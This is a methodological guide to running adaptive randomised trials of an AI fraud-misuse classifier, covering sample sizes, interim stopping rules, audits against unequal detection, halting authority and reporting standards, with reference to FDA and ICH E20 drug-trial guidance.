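- The existing detector flags 400 new clusters of linked accounts a week for possible fraud.
- The grader records at least one successful misuse in 10% of control clusters within two weeks of assignment.
- The grader finds 80% of the control clusters that succeed.
- Reviewers need up to one more week to confirm the recorded successes.
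- An auditor needs ten minutes to check a cluster.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Effect sought | A fall in recorded success from 10% to 7% of clusters |
| Unit | Accounts that share a payment card, device or phone number |
| Control condition | The existing safeguards without the new classifier |
| Main outcome | Whether any account in the cluster gets usable help with fraud within 14 days, according to a grader who doesn't know the group |
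| Stages | Two, each enrolling 2,000 clusters over five weeks, followed by three weeks for outcomes and review |
| Starting split | 50:50 |
| Minimum control share | 30% |
| Main analysis | A comparison within each stage, with equal weight for the two stages |
| Audit sample | From each group, 700 clusters with no recorded success in the first stage and 300 in the second |
| Power to halt | A named safety officer from outside the team that built the classifier |

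The trial takes 16 weeks. The effect sought is the smallest reduction that the developer has decided would make up for the legitimate requests the classifier will block, not a forecast of the result. Because each cluster counts once whatever its size, the developer also reports how many accounts obtained help.

At the interim analysis, after the first stage, the developer divides the difference between the groups' success rates by its standard error. The result, z, is positive if the safeguard group has less misuse.

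| First-stage z | Next step | Chance if the classifier is useless | Chance if it cuts misuse from 10% to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Consider stopping | 50% | 1% |
| 0 to 1 | Continue at 50:50 | 34% | 7% |
| 1 to 2.80 | Continue at 70:30 in favour of the safeguard | 16% | 57% |
| 2.80 or more | Stop and release the classifier | 0.3% | 35% |

100 successes among 1,000 control clusters and 65 among 1,000 clusters with the classifier would be just enough to stop the trial early. If the trial continues, the final threshold is 1.98, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

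For the final test, the developer adds the z values from the two stages and divides by √2. Suppose the first stage has equal groups, with 100 successes among controls and 80 among safeguarded clusters, so z is 1.56 and the split moves to 70:30. In the second stage there are 60 successes among 600 controls and 98 among 1,400 safeguarded clusters, which gives a z of 2.14. The combined value is 2.62, above the threshold of 1.98. When the stages are weighted by their precision, the estimated reduction is about 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 4.3.

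*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug trials from the US Food and Drug Administration, includes one approach to response-adaptive allocation that changes the odds only once or a few times and combines the stages with weights chosen beforehand. Drift between the stages can't create a false effect, because each stage's z-statistic uses only concurrent controls.

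**Whether to shift the allocation.** Moving to 70:30 puts 400 more clusters in the safeguard group and should prevent about 12 successes. The shift happens in only 57% of trials of an effective classifier, so it prevents about seven on average. It also lowers the trial's power by about two percentage points, to 90%. Each week without an effective classifier allows another 12 successes, so if a missed effect would keep the classifier out of service for more than about six months, the loss of power outweighs the benefit of the shift. Most developers should therefore delete the shift from the protocol and keep the split at 50:50.

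The audit is meant to prevent the worst error, which would be releasing a useless classifier because it made fraud harder to see. A useless classifier would produce the 3-point effect if the grader found only 56% of successes in the safeguard group, compared with 80% among controls. Auditors would then find missed successes in about 5.9% of the safeguard clusters they check and 2.8% of the control clusters. Checking 700 clusters per group gives about an 82% chance of detecting that difference before the odds change. The 1,400 checks take about 230 hours, which is full-time work for two people during the three-week gap.

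**Halting the trial.** The safety officer can halt the trial at any time without anyone's approval. Depending on the problem, halting means either giving the classifier to every cluster or switching it off for all of them. The officer must act if any of these limits is passed, all of which are policy choices:

- More than 15% of control clusters succeed in two consecutive weekly intakes. In the first stage, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if the true rate were 10%.
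- Investigators trace a loss of more than $50,000 to a control cluster.
- Auditors find that the classifier wrongly blocked more than 5% of innocent clusters.
- Attackers find a technique that defeats the existing safeguards in both groups, or reviewers fall more than a week behind.

The last limit follows advice from Highnam and colleagues, who recommend listing even obvious reasons to stop a trial, such as an unexpected attack technique or so many attacks that the recording system breaks down. They also recommend expert review if an adaptive rule tries to make a group too small.

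In drug trials, an independent committee normally sees the interim results for each group and makes recommendations, but the company running the trial decides whether to stop. The fraud protocol also has an outside committee, but gives the safety officer more authority than a drug-trial committee has, because fraud victims never agreed to take part and the developer may be reluctant to abandon its trial.

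### Choosing the design

| Situation | Design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard, and a decision that affects far more accounts than the trial enrols | Fixed equal allocation with planned chances to stop early | Half the accounts go without the safeguard until the trial ends |
| Several candidate safeguards that probably differ in effect, with outcomes that arrive quickly | Adaptive allocation among the candidates, with at least an equal share for the control group | A harder analysis and imprecise results for candidates that lose accounts |
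| Attackers with several accounts, most of which the developer can link beforehand | Random assignment of clusters, with a split close to even | A larger sample |
| Potentially catastrophic or irreversible harm, too few cases, or successes that nobody can count reliably | No live trial | No direct measurement of the effect on real misuse |

A developer can combine cluster assignment with either kind of allocation, as the fraud protocol does. If attackers still move freely between the groups, the developer may have to compare separate populations or switch the safeguard on and off for the whole service.

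Adaptive allocation needs fast outcomes. In the fraud protocol, 1,200 eligible clusters arrive during the three weeks before the interim results are ready. They stay outside the trial with only the existing safeguards. At the assumed rates, about 36 of them obtain help that an effective classifier would have prevented, which is three times the number prevented by the shift to 70:30. An equal-allocation trial could keep enrolling during those weeks, but it would need different stopping thresholds to allow for the outcomes that arrived late.

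The FDA draft warns that adaptive allocation can leave too little data on a treatment that is less effective but has a better balance of benefits and risks. The same can happen in a trial of several safeguards. Suppose a blocking classifier prevents 40% of fraud and interrupts 6% of legitimate users, while a warning prevents 30% and interrupts 1%. An allocation rule based only on fraud would move accounts away from the warning, although the developer might prefer the warning. The developer could include interruptions to legitimate users in the rule or guarantee every safeguard a minimum share of accounts.

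A live trial can require too many cases to be feasible, even when the harm is moderate. If only 0.1% of clusters succeeded, detecting a 30% reduction with 90% power would take almost 400,000 clusters, or 19 years at 400 a week. The developer would learn more from red-teaming, using a decoy, or studying a milder and more common form of misuse.

Deterministic rules are unsuitable for any of these designs. An example is a rule that gives the next account the same treatment after a good outcome and the other treatment after a bad one. Drug regulators discourage deterministic rules because people can predict the next assignment. An attacker could predict it too, and open an account when the next one would go into the control group.

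### Warning signs in the data

Comparing each group with its own earlier results helps to separate the main causes of a changing effect.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse rises or falls in both groups together | Drift | Compare the groups within each stage and do not pool the stages |
| Control misuse rises as the control group shrinks, while misuse in the safeguard group stays level | Displacement | Return to 50:50, look for missed links and treat the estimate as too high |
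| The effect shrinks from week to week while control misuse stays level | Attacker adaptation | Report the latest effect separately and enrol more concurrent controls |
| The effect changes on the day of a patch | An unstable treatment | Report results for each version |
| New links appear between accounts in different groups | Missed clusters | Keep the original assignments, report how many links cross between groups and stay close to 50:50 |
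| Auditors find more missed misuse in one group | Unequal detection | Freeze the odds and correct each group's rate separately |
| Group sizes do not match the planned odds | Faulty assignment or lost records | Find the fault before anyone looks at the outcomes |

The last check is easy. If the software assigns 2,000 clusters independently with even odds, a split as uneven as 1,070 to 930 should occur less than once in 500 trials.

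Other signs that fraudsters have moved to control accounts are much weaker. Suppose the fraud classifier really prevents 30% of successes, but half of the fraudsters it stops then succeed through an unlinked control account. At 50:50, the control group's rate would be 11.5% and the measured reduction would be 39%. At 70:30, the control rate would rise to 13.5% and the measured reduction to 48%. With groups of this size, a test comparing the two control rates would detect the rise only about one time in five, so the developer shouldn't take a non-significant result as evidence that nobody moved.

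Several causes can also act at once. If misuse is falling for reasons unrelated to the safeguard while attackers learn to evade it, the safeguard group's rate may stay level while the control group's falls. Comparing the ratio of the two rates from week to week would reveal that the safeguard is becoming less effective, but a chart of the safeguard group alone would not.

For drug trials, the FDA draft recommends discussing with regulators beforehand whether the stages are large enough to show the effect of an adaptation. It also recommends that the final interpretation account for differences between stages, changes in who joined, and who had access to interim results.

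### What to fix in advance and what to report

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025, and the FDA published it for comment that September, marked "Not for implementation".

E20 was probably still a draft in early December 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list it among the guidelines adopted or advancing after ICH's June meeting. ICH scheduled its next assembly for 17 and 18 November, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that ICH announced the adoption of a different guideline on 19 November, but does not mention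 E20. A developer should therefore check E20's status before citing it.

The draft leaves existing regional guidance in force, which in the United States is FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs. *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025), a post on a biostatistics blog, compares the two. The guidance and the draft cover drug trials and place no obligation on AI developers, but most of their advice also applies to trials of AI safeguards.

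Under the FDA draft, the people running a trial should specify and justify the following before it starts, in addition to the usual parts of a trial plan:

- the number and timing of interim analyses
- what may change, and the rule for changing it
- the methods for the interim and final analyses
- the exact effect that the final analysis will estimate
- the measures that protect the trial from people who learn the interim results

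The draft also calls for a comparison with alternatives, including designs that don't adapt. European drug companies and industry groups objected to this, arguing that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than others (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). For a safeguard trial, the extra work is worthwhile. In the fraud protocol, a short calculation showed that the adaptive step would usually do more harm than good.

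The developer can make the same comparison more thoroughly with simulations. It should simulate the proposed design and a simpler benchmark under the same conditions, including drift, displacement and a fading effect. It should then compare their false-positive rates, power, bias, interval coverage, sample size and duration, looking at the worst results as well as the averages.

The combined z test in the fraud protocol remains valid if the committee overrules the allocation rule at the interim analysis, for example by keeping the allocation at 50:50 after legitimate users complain. A re-randomisation test doesn't allow this, because the software can't re-run a decision that people made by judgement. The protocol should therefore state which decisions are binding.

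**Who may see interim results.** Fraud investigators who learned that the classifier was doing well might examine control accounts more closely. Someone who knows the allocation rule can also infer something about the result from the new odds. In the fraud protocol, a move to 70:30 would reveal only that z was between 1 and 2.80. PANDA's *General considerations about adaptive trials*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes bias from such inferences as the hardest kind to control, especially when participants know their treatment, as attackers who see a block message do at least in part.

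Staff need very little information to keep a trial running. GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* gives an example from the 2019 guidance, in which the organisers increase the sample size but tell hospitals only that enrolment has not reached its target. An AI developer could similarly tell its engineers only that the trial is continuing. The developer also has to keep the protocol from attackers. It could deposit a dated copy with an outside reviewer before the trial and publish it afterwards, without details that would help someone evade the classifier.

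**What to publish.** Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues (2020) wrote the main reporting checklist for adaptive trials, *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*. They consider it essential to distinguish planned changes from unplanned ones, and warn that incomplete reports make adaptive trials hard to reproduce and interpret. For instance, if the developer in the fraud trial returned to 50:50 after noticing displacement, readers would need to know whether the protocol had provided for that.

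For each stage of a safeguard trial, the developer should publish the dates, the planned and actual split, the safeguard version, and the numbers of clusters and successes in each group. It should also publish the audit results and the interim results behind every change. Robertson and colleagues observe that reports on adaptive designs measure benefit to participants less often than statistical performance, although that benefit is the most common reason for adapting. The developer should therefore estimate how many successful misuses the changing odds prevented, compared with an equal split.

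### Questions for a published result

- **What did the control group receive?**
- **Who could enter the trial, and did a detector choose them?**
- **How many accounts and successful misuses did each group have at each stage?**
- **Who judged success, and who looked for misuse that the grader had missed?** The audit should cover both groups.
- **Did the developer analyse the units it assigned?**
- **Do the results within each stage agree with the pooled result?**
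- **Did total misuse fall, or did it rise in the control group?**
- **How large was the effect in the final weeks?** The answer should include an interval and the number of concurrent controls.
- **How many legitimate users did the safeguard block?** A trial that stopped early for success may have too little data to tell.
- **What changed after the trial began, and who decided?** Without a dated protocol, nobody outside the company can tell a planned change from a convenient one.
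- **How many other safeguards did the developer test?** If it ran 20 trials of useless safeguards at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one appeared to reduce misuse significantly.
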